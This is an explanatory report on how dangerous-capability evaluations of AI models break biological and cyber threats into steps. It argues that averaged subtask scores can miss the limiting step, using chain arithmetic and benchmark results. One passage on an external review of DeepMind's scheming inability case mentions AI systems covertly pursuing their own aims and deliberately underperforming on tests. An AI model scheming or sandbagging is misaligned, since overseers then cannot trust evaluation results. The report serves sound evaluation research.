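# How dangerous-capability tests can sample the easy steps of a threat and miss the step that limits it

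## Threat models, steps and bottlenecks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could enable a serious harm, such as a biological attack or a destructive cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations during development and before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the practice. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The results inform a company's decisions about safeguards and further development. Evaluators break the harm into steps, give the model tasks that resemble some of the steps, and infer from the scores how dangerous the model is.

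A trip abroad shows how that reasoning can fail. Suppose a traveller has to choose dates, book a flight, get a visa, pack, and reach the airport on time. Almost everyone manages the other steps, but the consulate rejects nine in ten visa applications from people in this traveller's position. A phone assistant that handled every step perfectly except the visa would score four out of five, yet about as many people would arrive as before. Far more would arrive with an assistant that was good only at winning visa approvals, even though it would score one out of five.

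Evaluators start from a *threat model*, a description of who could cause a given harm, by what route and with what resources. The *actor* is the person, group or autonomously acting AI system that attempts the harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues build each threat model from an actor, a means of attack and a target. Their running example is a technical non-expert who uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum also asks companies to write down their assumptions about how capable the attacker is and what tools, skills and resources an attack needs.

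Evaluators break the threat model into a list of steps, called the *decomposition*. They test a step with a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for the real one. The *subtask score* is the average or total result over the proxy tasks, like the assistant's marks out of five. *End-to-end success* means completing the whole chain, which for the traveller means arriving. *Uplift* is how much better an actor does with the AI system than without it, so an assistant that books flights for people who could already book them provides very little.

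The *limiting step*, or *bottleneck*, is the step whose difficulty does most to keep a given actor from completing the route. Difficulty can mean a low chance of success, a high cost or a long delay, and the hardest step may depend on which measure is used. For the traveller, the visa has the lowest chance of success, while the flight may cost the most money. Two analysts can therefore use "bottleneck" for different steps. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word for the steps that pose "the most significant obstacles" to malicious actors, but does not specify how to measure those obstacles.

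### Why evaluators test steps

Nobody can lawfully or safely test a threat directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon and counting how many succeed. Even the most realistic simulations therefore often rely on proxies, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges for chemical, biological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks. Trials in which people attempt a long sequence of tasks with and without a model are also expensive, so the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model and suggests running them periodically instead.

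Evaluators also have a statistical reason to score steps separately. A test that gives credit only for finishing the whole chain can't distinguish between models that all fail it. If last year's model completes two steps of a six-step task before getting stuck and this year's completes five, both score zero. Scoring each step shows the progress, which makes it useful as an early warning, but it doesn't show how hard the sixth step is.

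All of this depends on the proxies resembling what they stand for. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one where performance must correlate with performance on the capability of concern. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, suggests that researchers first check whether a proxy predicts results on similar but distinct tasks. It gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a passing mark, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. This threshold is modest, because a proxy could meet it and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would still have to assume that the relationship extends to the dangerous task they cannot run.

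### Borrowed lists of steps

Evaluators of cyber risk took their breakdowns of attacks into steps largely from people who defend computer networks. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), written for the American defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin adapted the military idea of a kill chain to describe intrusions as a sequence of stages. They were writing about well-resourced attackers whose campaigns last for years. Packt's *Cyber Kill Chain®* lists the seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. According to Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, an adversary must complete these stages to reach its objective. If so, a defender who reliably blocks any one stage stops the attack, and help with the other six does the attacker little good.

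ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is instead organised by the attacker's goals. Its top-level entries are "tactics", which MITRE defines as the attacker's reasons for acting, such as getting into a network, moving through it or stealing data. An attacker need not pursue all of them or follow a fixed order. The catalogue for company networks had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", bringing the total to 15 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The October 2026 release lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under the tactics.

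The split affects any score that gives each tactic equal weight. Evading defences would have counted for one fourteenth of the total before April 2026 and two fifteenths afterwards, nearly double, although no attacker's task had changed. MITRE designed the catalogue to describe behaviour, so the number of entries under a heading does not necessarily reflect how difficult those behaviours are.

The public lists for biological threats are much coarser. One list from the Frontier Model Forum divides the process into operational steps that begin with ideation, design and acquisition. At each step, it allows for tests of the direct knowledge needed to carry out the step and the tacit knowledge needed when something goes wrong. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words and that people mostly learn by practice. Developers' own danger thresholds use still broader stages. In *Frontier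 AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Forum found that most published thresholds are variations on a single question: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise "to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. This question includes an actor, a rough route and a comparison that makes it a question about uplift.

None of these lists identifies the limiting step. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its cyber report that critical bottlenecks may occur at any stage of the kill chain. To find them, evaluators have to consult experts or analyse the routes formally, for instance with attack trees, which diagram the alternative ways to reach a goal.

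### Relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments

The Forum's 2025 report sorts current practice into three kinds of assessment. One of them, the *relative capability assessment*, compares a new model with models that evaluators have already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model that its developer considered safe without safeguards, the developer can conclude that the new model is safe without them too. If it performs about as well as a model that particular safeguards made safe, the developer can conclude that it is safe with similar safeguards. The developer doesn't need to know which step limits attackers, because a model that is worse at every step is worse at that one too. The inference holds only if the tests track broad ability and the earlier judgment was correct.

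A *bottleneck assessment* tests for specific capabilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, experts think novices fail at biological weapons because they cannot do the laboratory work, so evaluators test whether the model enables them to do it. A model's failure on this test can establish that the risk is low enough even without safeguards, because the obstacle would remain if everyone had the model. Passing does not establish that the harm is feasible, since other obstacles may remain. But a model that overcomes every bottleneck the developer can identify becomes a candidate for precautionary safeguards or further testing.

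In a *threat simulation assessment*, participants or the model itself work through a substantial part of the threat from beginning to end, with safe substitutes for the dangerous elements. Evaluators might give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare how many in each group complete the sequence. Such a trial can show that a model gives an attacker little help in realistic conditions even if it does well on narrow tasks. It can also measure how much the model raises the success rate, which evaluators can combine with estimates of how many people might attempt the harm.

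Unlike a simulation, a bottleneck assessment depends on experts naming the right step, because their choice determines what evaluators measure. The Frontier Model Forum counts a wrongly specified bottleneck among the method's limitations. In a simulation, a step that no expert mentioned can still stop participants from finishing. But a trial can reveal the limiting step only within the part of the route it covers, and organisers supply participants with a defined goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain.

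The Forum outlines a rough order for using these methods. Developers can clear weaker models by comparison, look for bottlenecks when comparison is not enough, and run simulations when they cannot identify any remaining bottleneck. It adds that practice is less tidy and that the line between bottleneck tests and simulations is not always clear. Still, when a model is too capable to clear by comparison, this order relies a good deal on the experts' list of obstacles before anyone runs a simulation.

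### The inability argument

Developers can present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. An *inability argument* is a case that a model is safe because it lacks the capability a harm would require. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans and colleagues contrast inability arguments with arguments from control, where existing safeguards prevent the harm, and from trustworthiness, where the system could do the harm but reliably will not. In 2024 they judged that developers were relying largely on inability, whether or not those developers said so.

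The template shows where proxy tasks enter. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Below it are claims about particular threat models, including the one involving a non-expert and critical infrastructure. Evaluators cannot test those claims directly, so the next step, called substitution, replaces a claim about the real world with a claim about a test. "The model cannot help a non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure" becomes "the model did not score above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on this set of exercises". The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a hidden string of characters. A program can grade them instantly by checking whether the solver found the string.

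Proxy tasks can substitute for the real task only if they represent it. Goemans and colleagues treat this as a separate claim that needs its own support from experts or from experiments with people of known skill. Under their demanding condition, the proxy tasks are adequate if failing them implies that the threat model is of no concern. When every step in a chain is necessary, a single step can meet that condition if the actor cannot do it alone, has no way around it and gets no useful help with it from the model. Failures on steps the actor could manage anyway add no support, however many the evaluators collect. Goemans and colleagues also name two ways task selection can go wrong. Commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on, and because abilities interact, a combined score may not reflect the full breadth of what the model can do in practice.

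Outside reviewers raised a related objection to Google DeepMind's inability case for scheming, which argues that an AI system is unable to covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents their counter-cases, which are arguments built to attack the developer's own. One is that the evaluations observe behaviour in specific tasks, while the safety claim is that the system lacks dangerous internal capabilities. The reviewers add, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes decision to deploy it. A counter-case is one-sided by design, and part of this one applies mainly to scheming, such as the complaint that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. But failing some tasks is different from lacking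 a capability, and this problem affects every inability argument, including those about human misuse.

### How the limiting step depends on the actor

If a traveller's passport exempts her from the visa requirement, a different one of the five steps limits her, perhaps paying for the flight. The limiting step also varies between attackers. A novice may be unable to do the technical work. An expert can do it, but may lack materials, money or a way into the target. An insider already has access and may lack only the expertise to use it.

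*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. Every actor already has part of the ladder, built from expertise, equipment, staff and access, and an AI system can add some of the missing rungs. Carter Musheno, who wrote the post, is an intern at the think tank, and the picture is an aid to thinking with no measurements behind it. In one of the post's examples, researchers in 2026 used AI to design complete genomes, some of which worked when they made and tested them. The project required expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Musheno therefore sees little benefit for a novice, who has none of these, and possibly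 real help for a laboratory that already has them.

The Frontier Model Forum found that published cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft's "critical" level is an exception. It covers both a low-skilled actor who can exploit major vulnerabilities with the model's help and an expert, well-funded actor who can use the model to develop new strategies against hardened targets.

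This complicates one assumption in the template by Goemans and colleagues, who advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" threat models, those that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that cannot enable these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That works if every actor needs the same kind of help and stronger actors just need more of it, but it can fail if a model too weak to help a novice through the whole route still gives an expert the one thing they were missing.

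A *false alarm* is a test result that evaluators interpret as danger even though the limiting step still blocks the actor. A *false reassurance* is a result that they interpret as safety even though the limiting step has become easier, or they misidentified that step or never tested it. Whether a result is either one depends on the actor in the threat model. For example, finding that a model gives no useful help with practical laboratory work may correctly reassure evaluators about novices but falsely reassure them about a skilled team that needed help only with design.

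## How the choice of steps changes the score: the arithmetic of a chain

The same set of tests can produce a false alarm about one model and false reassurance about another, even if every test is accurate. This happens because the chance of end-to-end success is the product of the chances of success at each step, while a subtask score is usually an average.

Suppose an actor has only one route and has to complete n steps. Let p1 be the probability of completing the first step, p2 the probability of completing the second once the first has succeeded, and so on. The probability P of completing the whole chain is

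P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

The mean subtask score over the same steps is (p1 + p2 + ... + pn) / n. If any one probability drops to zero, P also drops to zero, but the mean drops by at most 1/n.

### A five-step example

In a hypothetical chain of five steps, an unaided actor succeeds at each step with probability 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02. The product is P = 0.00336, or 0.34%, so about one attempt in 300 succeeds. Suppose evaluators have good tests for the first four steps but no safe test for the fifth. The unaided actor's mean score on the four tested steps is 65%.

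Suppose the actor now has access to one of two AI models. Model A is a good general assistant that raises the probability of success at each of the first four steps to 0.95 but doesn't help with the fifth. Model B doesn't help with the first four steps but raises the probability of success at the fifth from 0.02 to 0.20.

| | Unaided | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.95 each | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.95 each |
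| Step 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean score, steps 1 to 4 | 65% | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| Mean score, all five steps | 52% | 76% | 56% | 80% |
| End-to-end success (P) | 0.34% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 16% |

Model A raises the score on the test suite from 65% to 95%, but P reaches only 1.6%. Even perfect help with those four steps could not push P past 2%, because the fifth step would still stop 98 of every 100 actors who reached it. Evaluators who took 95% to mean that most actors could now carry out the harm would be raising a false alarm. Model B leaves the suite's score unchanged but raises P tenfold, so evaluators would be wrong to conclude from the score that model B made no difference.

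Model A still raises the chance of success nearly fivefold, from 0.34% to 1.6%. If 1,000 people made the attempt, about 3 would succeed unaided, 16 with model A and 34 with model B. A developer concerned about total successes across many attempts therefore has reason to care about the increase from model A. But a developer who relied on the test scores would still treat A as much more dangerous than B, when B is about twice as dangerous as A.

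If the evaluators keep averaging, adding a test for the fifth step does not correct the ranking. Model A scores 76% over all five steps and model B scores 56%. The average gives every percentage point the same weight, so model A's gain of 120 points across four steps outweighs model B's gain of 18 points on one.

A mean score puts a ceiling on P if the tests cover every step and each score equals the actor's real chance at that step. For a given mean m, the product is largest when all the scores are equal, so P can be at most m to the power n. With a mean of 80% over five steps, P can be as high as 33%. But P could also be zero, because four scores of 100% and one of zero have the same mean. If the suite leaves out a step, the ceiling reflects only the steps that the evaluators tested.

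### Headroom

The *headroom* of a step is the factor by which the probability of end-to-end success, P, would rise if that step were certain to succeed. The step's probability p would become 1 in the product and the other factors would stay the same, so P would become P/p, and the headroom is 1/p.

In the example, the first four steps have headrooms of 1.25, 1.43, 1.67 and 2, and the fifth has a headroom of 50. Making the fourth step certain would double P to 0.67%, while making the fifth certain would raise it to 16.8%. Headrooms multiply, so perfecting all of the first four steps would raise P by a factor of about 6, to the 2% limit on what model A can do.

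The easy steps also matter in this formula, because equal *proportional* gains on any step raise P equally. Raising the fourth step by a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.55, has the same effect on P as raising the fifth by a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.022. But the easier steps have less room to improve. The fourth step's probability can double only once before it reaches certainty, and the first's can't double at all, while the fifth's can double five times and still be only 64%.

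A gain of one percentage point raises P more when the step starts from a lower probability. Raising the first step from 80% to 81% increases P by about 1%, while raising the fifth from 2% to 3% increases it by 50%. Test reports usually give results in percentage points, so readers need to know a step's starting probability to tell how much a five-point improvement raises P.

### The O-ring model

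Economists had a version of this formula long before anyone used it to think about AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production processes in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. His title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. His formula for expected output is

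E(y) = k^α × (q1 × q2 × ... × qn) × nB

Here k is the capital the firm uses, α sets how strongly capital affects output, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. Each q is a worker's skill, which Kremer defines as the expected share of the product's value that survives the worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of making the product worthless. In that case, multiplying the q's works like the chain formula.

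Kremer shows that skill at one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well, and he uses this to explain why highly skilled workers end up in the same firms. The same effect appears in the last column of the table. Model B's help with the fifth step adds 3 percentage points to P for the unaided actor. For an actor who already has model A, or who is an expert at the first four steps, the same help adds almost 15 points. Evaluators who measure uplift only among novices could badly underestimate the absolute increase for experts, even though the proportional increase is tenfold for both groups.

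Small differences in skill also compound when they affect every task. If all the workers in a ten-task process get 10% better, output rises by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, before counting any extra capital. Kremer uses this to help explain why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries.

### What the simple formula assumes

Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. In an attack chain, the same actor may carry out every step, so the outcomes tend to be related. Suppose half of all actors are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate on each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% of attempts actually succeed at both steps, because nine in ten of the actors who get past the first step are skilled. Each p therefore has to be the probability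 of success at that step given success at the earlier ones.

Separate tests can also overestimate how well a model would do. Evaluators who test the third step on its own normally start the model from perfect results for the first two. In a real chain, the model would have to build on its own earlier work, including flaws too small to count as failures. Its success rate at the third step could be lower than in the isolated test.

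Retries make a bigger difference. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. But an attacker may be able to replace quality with quantity by trying again. If the fifth step in the example is easy to repeat and each try is independent, fifty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. If each try uses up a scarce resource or risks alerting someone, the actor may get only one try, with a 2% chance of success. A step's probability therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts the actor can make. With unlimited independent tries, headroom is also the average number of tries needed to succeed, which is 1/p for a step with success probability p and fifty for the fifth step.

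The formula also describes only one route. If the actor can bypass the fifth step, P is higher than the product, and finding the limiting step requires an attack tree.

### The same problem measured in cost

Some steps are nearly certain to succeed eventually but take a lot of money or time. The arithmetic changes for these steps because the money or time they take adds up along the chain. If a model removes a share f of the total, the actor still has to spend the remaining 1 − f. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in the 1960s to show why adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. More generally, if a model reduces a share f of the total by a factor of s, the actor still has to spend (1 − f) + f/s of the original total. However large s becomes, this fraction never falls below 1 − f.

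Suppose causing the harm takes 100 units of effort, with 5 for each of the first four steps and 80 for the fifth. A model that eliminates the effort in the first four steps reduces the total by only a fifth, to 80. A model that halves the effort in the fifth step reduces the total to 60. An evaluator who tested only the first four steps would give the first model a perfect score and the second a zero.

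The same proportional gain is no longer worth the same at every step. Halving the cost of one of the small steps saves 2.5 units, while halving the cost of the large one saves 40. A cheap step matters less because it makes up little of the total cost, whereas with probabilities an easy step matters less because it has little room to improve. For real threats, people who know the work have to supply the cost shares.

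The order of the steps also affects how many resources failed attempts use, although it doesn't change P if the probabilities stay the same. In a version of Kremer's model where workers perform tasks one after another and discard failures along the way, the most skilled workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. He gives the example of a painting on which Rembrandt's assistants do the earlier parts and Rembrandt adds the face and hands. In the five-step example, about 17% of attempts reach the fifth step, and nearly all of those fail after using the resources needed for the first four. If the actor could attempt the hard step first, 98% of attempts would end before using any resources on the other steps.

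### Bottlenecks and ordinary compounding

P can be low without a bottleneck. Ten steps with a 70% chance each give a P of 0.7 to the power 10, or 2.8%. Nine certain steps and one with a 2.8% chance give the same P. In the first chain, every step has a headroom of 1.43, so perfecting any one step only raises P to 4%. In the second, perfecting the hard step raises P to 100%. The mean step score is 70% for the first chain and 90% for the second, so the chain with the bottleneck looks easier.

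Logarithms make the difference easier to describe because they turn the product into a sum. Each step's share of the total difficulty is the logarithm of its probability divided by the logarithm of P. In the ten-step chain, every step has a 10% share. In the five-step example, the fifth step has a 69% share and the fourth, the next largest, has 12%. These shares describe a chain more fully than a yes-or-no judgement about whether it has a bottleneck, but they still depend on how finely the analyst divides the route. Splitting the 2% step into two steps of 14% each would leave P almost unchanged but make the bottleneck look half as severe.

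When difficulty is spread evenly across the steps, the average subtask score is quite informative, and evaluators would be right to worry about a model that gets better at everything they can measure. Raising all ten steps from 70% to 80% raises P from 2.8% to 10.7%, and raising them to 90% brings it to 35%. The false alarm in the five-step example depends on the fifth step being much harder than the others and model A giving no help with it.

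### Measured chains: AstaBench

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) measured both step scores and end-to-end success in ordinary scientific work. It tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, on a range of research tasks. In the end-to-end tasks, the agent gets a question about AI or language processing and a detailed description of how to investigate it. It must then write the code, run the experiment, analyse the results and produce a report. A language model grades the work against a list of required items, typically 10 to 15 per task.

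The best agents met about 70% of a task's items on average but hardly ever met all of them. On the standard set of 40 tasks, Asta Panda scored 70.5% and completed none, while Asta CodeScientist scored 65.3% and completed two (5%). On the harder set, also of 40 tasks, Asta Panda scored 68.2%, and each agent completed one task (3%). With numbers this small, the difference between the agents could easily be luck, but the results show that an agent with a higher average does not necessarily complete more tasks.

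Bragg and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to compounding, with the same calculation as above, in which ten steps at 70% each come to about 3%. At 15 steps the figure would be 0.5%. The measured rates fit this range reasonably well, so compounding could explain them without any one step that defeats the agents, though the totals can't rule out such a step.

The Allen Institute for AI, which runs AstaBench, added newer models in its April *AstaBench update* (2026). Of these, GPT-5.5 led in coding, data analysis and, narrowly, literature understanding, while Claude Opus 4.7 led in end-to-end work. This reversal resembles the one between models A and B, but it's weak evidence for the same mechanism because the coding and data analysis tests use separate problems rather than steps of the end-to-end tasks, and a Claude model graded the end-to-end work. The update gives average scores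 for the new models but no new rate of fully completed tasks.

A more recent result does include that rate. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their research agent, using a DeepSeek model, met 416 of 507 required items (82.1%) across the 40 harder tasks and completed four tasks (10%). The tasks had 12.7 items on average, and 0.821 to the power 12.7 is about 8%, so compounding alone would predict roughly three completed tasks. These are the developers' own figures, and their comparison with the earlier 3% is not quite like for like because Ai2 had since replaced the grading model with a stricter one. Even so, the average rose from about 70% to 82% while completed tasks rose from one to four, a steep gain of the kind one would expect in a chain without a dominant bottleneck.

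Li and colleagues also counted what the agent missed. The most common gap was in repeated runs and statistical support, which affected 16 of the 40 tasks. Missing parts of the core method affected 11, missing measurements 10, and missing ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, 8. If the agent had always supplied the repeated runs and statistical support, at most 16 more tasks could have been complete, for a total of 20 out of 40 and a headroom of no more than 5. The true headroom is probably well below that, since the 36 incomplete tasks were missing an average of 2.5 items each. This breakdown is better evidence against a single limiting step than the 10% completion rate alone.

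However, the failures were not independent. Some tasks required particular outside models that the agent could not access, so it also lost the items for measuring and comparing those models. Shared causes like this concentrate failures in a few tasks and leave more of the others complete than independent failures would. Four completed tasks are too few to show whether this effect was large.

### When the pieces are right and the answer is wrong

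*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 21 biology tasks, shows a different pattern. Agents received raw or nearly raw data from published studies of individual cells, in research on cancer, embryo development and lung disease, and had to reach a scientific conclusion. A program checked each final answer against a fixed set of possible answers. Separately, language models scored the work against a list of important intermediate steps, which the researchers call chokepoints.

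Of 1,068 runs, 125 (11.7%) reached the right answer, but 1,066 received some credit for intermediate steps. The mean intermediate score was 75.9% for successful runs and 58.7% for failed ones. The best combination of model and supporting software, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, passed 16 of its 63 runs.

The intermediate score gave some information about whether a run would pass, but not much. Its correlation with passing was 0.29. Correlations with a rare yes-or-no outcome usually stay well below 1 even when the score is a good predictor, so the AUC is more useful here. It was 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen successful run would have a higher intermediate score than a randomly chosen failed run about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the tenth of runs with the highest intermediate scores, 47 of 106 passed and the other 59 ended in a wrong answer.

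Noisy grading can't explain much of this gap, because the four grading models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90. The models could still have made the same mistakes, for example by giving high scores to work that only looked competent. Diks and colleagues treat the scores as diagnostic and warn against reading them as a calibrated measure of scientific correctness.

The examples of failed runs suggest that agents often went wrong late in the task, when they had to decide which conclusion the evidence supported. They identified relevant groups of cells and plausible signals, then chose the largest signal or the explanation most familiar from the literature. In one task, agents had to compare tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells alone. The data could show that certain features were associated with contact, but not whether contact caused them. Agents often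 claimed a cause anyway, and no combination of model and software passed the task.

This looks more like a limiting step than the AstaBench results do, because many runs handled much of the analysis and then failed at the same kind of judgement. The evidence is still indirect, since Diks and colleagues did not publish a success probability for each step, so we can't calculate the headroom of the final judgement. They also acknowledge that their automatic grader can reject valid answers they didn't anticipate, which would make the last step look harder than it is. Researchers could settle the question by giving agents correct intermediate results and measuring how often they then reach the right conclusion.

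## How test tasks are chosen, and why the easily scored steps are seldom the limiting ones

In the five-step example, the step without a test was also the hardest. The arithmetic did not depend on this, but the way evaluators choose tasks makes it likely. A task usually has to be safe, legal, affordable and easy to grade before it goes into a test suite, and the steps that stop attackers often fail at least one of these requirements.

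### From a decision to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators should turn a safety concern into a test. The paper comes from Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests. Evaluators start with the decision the results will inform, such as whether to release a model. They then choose the relevant threat models and narrow each one to *risk scenarios*, which add details such as the target and the time frame. From the scenarios they derive the *critical capabilities*, the abilities that would make the most difference to the attacker. Finally, they set the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous.

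The running example is a decision-maker who worries that an AI system could help software developers with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year and their own jurisdiction, so evaluators can ignore nuclear scenarios if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants. The concern is also limited to insiders, meaning developers who work at the facility they would attack.

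Choosing an insider as the attacker removes several steps. An insider can already program and knows the basics of the facility's systems, so evaluators don't need to test whether a model helps with either. They can also skip outside reconnaissance, which means researching the target from public sources, because the insider already knows the target and would probably act from inside its network. Gekker and colleagues focus instead on moving from one computer to others in the network while still being able to run malicious code. A model would reach their sample threshold if its code did this and caused damage 10% of the time.

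Leaving out reconnaissance is reasonable here because this actor doesn't need help with it. But evaluators can also drop a step because it is hard to measure. Gekker and colleagues look for critical capabilities in attackers' "critical bottlenecks", in the most challenging parts of the work, and in abilities that let attackers operate on a much larger scale. They also want thresholds to be "reasonably convenient to measure", to correspond strongly to the threat model, and to be clear enough that experts will agree on whether a model has crossed them.

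The demand that a test task target a bottleneck can conflict with the demand that it be easy to measure. Suppose an insider's greatest difficulty is preparing for weeks without making colleagues suspicious. That bottleneck would be hard to measure, and experts could easily disagree about whether a model had helped. Movement through a network is much easier to test because evaluators can build a network and see how far the model's code gets.

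The conflict can arise before anyone sets a threshold, because Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to prioritise "specific measurable capabilities". Evaluators may then leave out a bottleneck because it is hard to measure, even though no one has judged it unimportant. Gekker and colleagues' guidelines are practitioners' advice, and they leave experimental validation to future work.

### How a threat becomes a test task

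METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, sets out its criteria for choosing tasks in *Desiderata*, a guide for people who submit them. The guide pairs unsuitable task ideas with better ones, and the table below gives four of these pairs. The last column is this report's own, based on comparing the two tasks in each pair.

| Original task | METR's objection | Replacement | What drops out |
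|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade a person playing a cybercrime victim to send money | Someone has to play the victim every time | Build a website that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange | Winning the victim's trust |
| Monitor a large company network and detect an attack | The network is complicated to set up | Work out from logs when and how an attack happened | Noticing the attack as it happens |
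| Exploit a flaw in a live website | Unethical and illegal | Find and fix a flaw in a website on the test machine | Attacking a system that is in use |
| Create a video game that people can play | Grading by hand takes time | Create a payment system that passes automated tests | Whether people can use the result |

The replacement tasks suit METR's aim of measuring a general ability to get things done. METR acknowledges in its *Autonomy evals guide* that these tasks are "not that closely tied to particular threat models", and says it would like tasks that correspond more clearly to the steps of concrete threats. The problem starts when someone treats a score on a replacement task as evidence about the task it replaced.

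### Steps with no known correct answer

A program can grade an answer only if someone already knows the right answer and has written it down. Tests graded this way therefore favour knowledge that already exists in writing, which an attacker can often look up. A model that supplies this knowledge may get a perfect score while providing very little uplift.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biorisk tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In ProtocolQA, a widely used set of questions, the model has to find an error that the question-writers inserted into a published laboratory procedure. A real attacker could read the correct version. Ho and Berg also doubt that the inserted errors resemble the ones people make in practice.

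Question-writers can partly avoid this problem. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains practical troubleshooting questions whose answers are not supposed to be on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and by June 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had scored 43.8%. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than ProtocolQA. But each question already describes the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong, decide which details mattered, and carry out the repair by hand.

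Gekker and colleagues point out that a model gets the same mark for a correct multiple-choice answer whether it understood the question, eliminated the wrong options or guessed. To prevent guessing, METR's guide replaces a yes-or-no question about digital evidence with one whose answer is a random string of ten characters. This works only for steps that end in an equally exact result.

### Steps that a program can't grade

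Automatic grading gives the same result every time, costs little to rerun and lets outsiders check a score. In an example protocol for testing autonomous AI, METR wanted the results to depend as little as possible on a small group's subjective judgements, because companies might base safety commitments on those results.

Automatic grading rules out most steps where success depends on how a person reacts. METR acknowledges in its guide that persuasion is relevant to many threat models, but is unlikely to accept persuasion tasks because they are "very difficult to evaluate objectively". The replacement task in the first row of the table tests web development. For a fraudster who can already build a website or pay someone to do it, the limiting step may be winning the victim's trust, and a web development score wouldn't show whether the model helps with that.

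Ho and Berg measured how much developers relied on automatic grading in their biological tests. Closed questions that a program could grade made up four of the ten tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). These counts are small, and the percentages depend on the definition. Counting another OpenAI test, which had open-ended questions and an automatic grader, would raise OpenAI's share to 75%.

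These shares describe what developers tested in mid-2025, and a developer may give one difficult trial more weight than several question sets. In three of Anthropic's other tests, people worked with the model or probed it for dangerous help. Still, on this count, at least two fifths of each company's tests could cover only steps that evaluators can turn into questions with fixed answers.

Evaluators can include more kinds of work if they use a language model to grade it, as AstaBench does for research reports. But scores can then change when the evaluators replace the grading model. Evaluators who want to compare results over several years therefore have a reason to avoid tasks graded this way, even when those tasks are more realistic.

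### Planning, integration and recovery

Tasks with a definite end are the easiest for a program to grade. A capture-the-flag exercise ends when the solver submits the hidden string, but a real intruder at that point may still have most of the operation left to do. According to *CyberPersistBench* (2026), capturing a flag or crashing a program does not show whether an AI agent can keep its access when the system changes or restarts. The paper describes these later stages as underexplored compared with finding and exploiting flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) identifies other gaps in current benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring), including combining several flaws into one attack and controlling compromised machines remotely.

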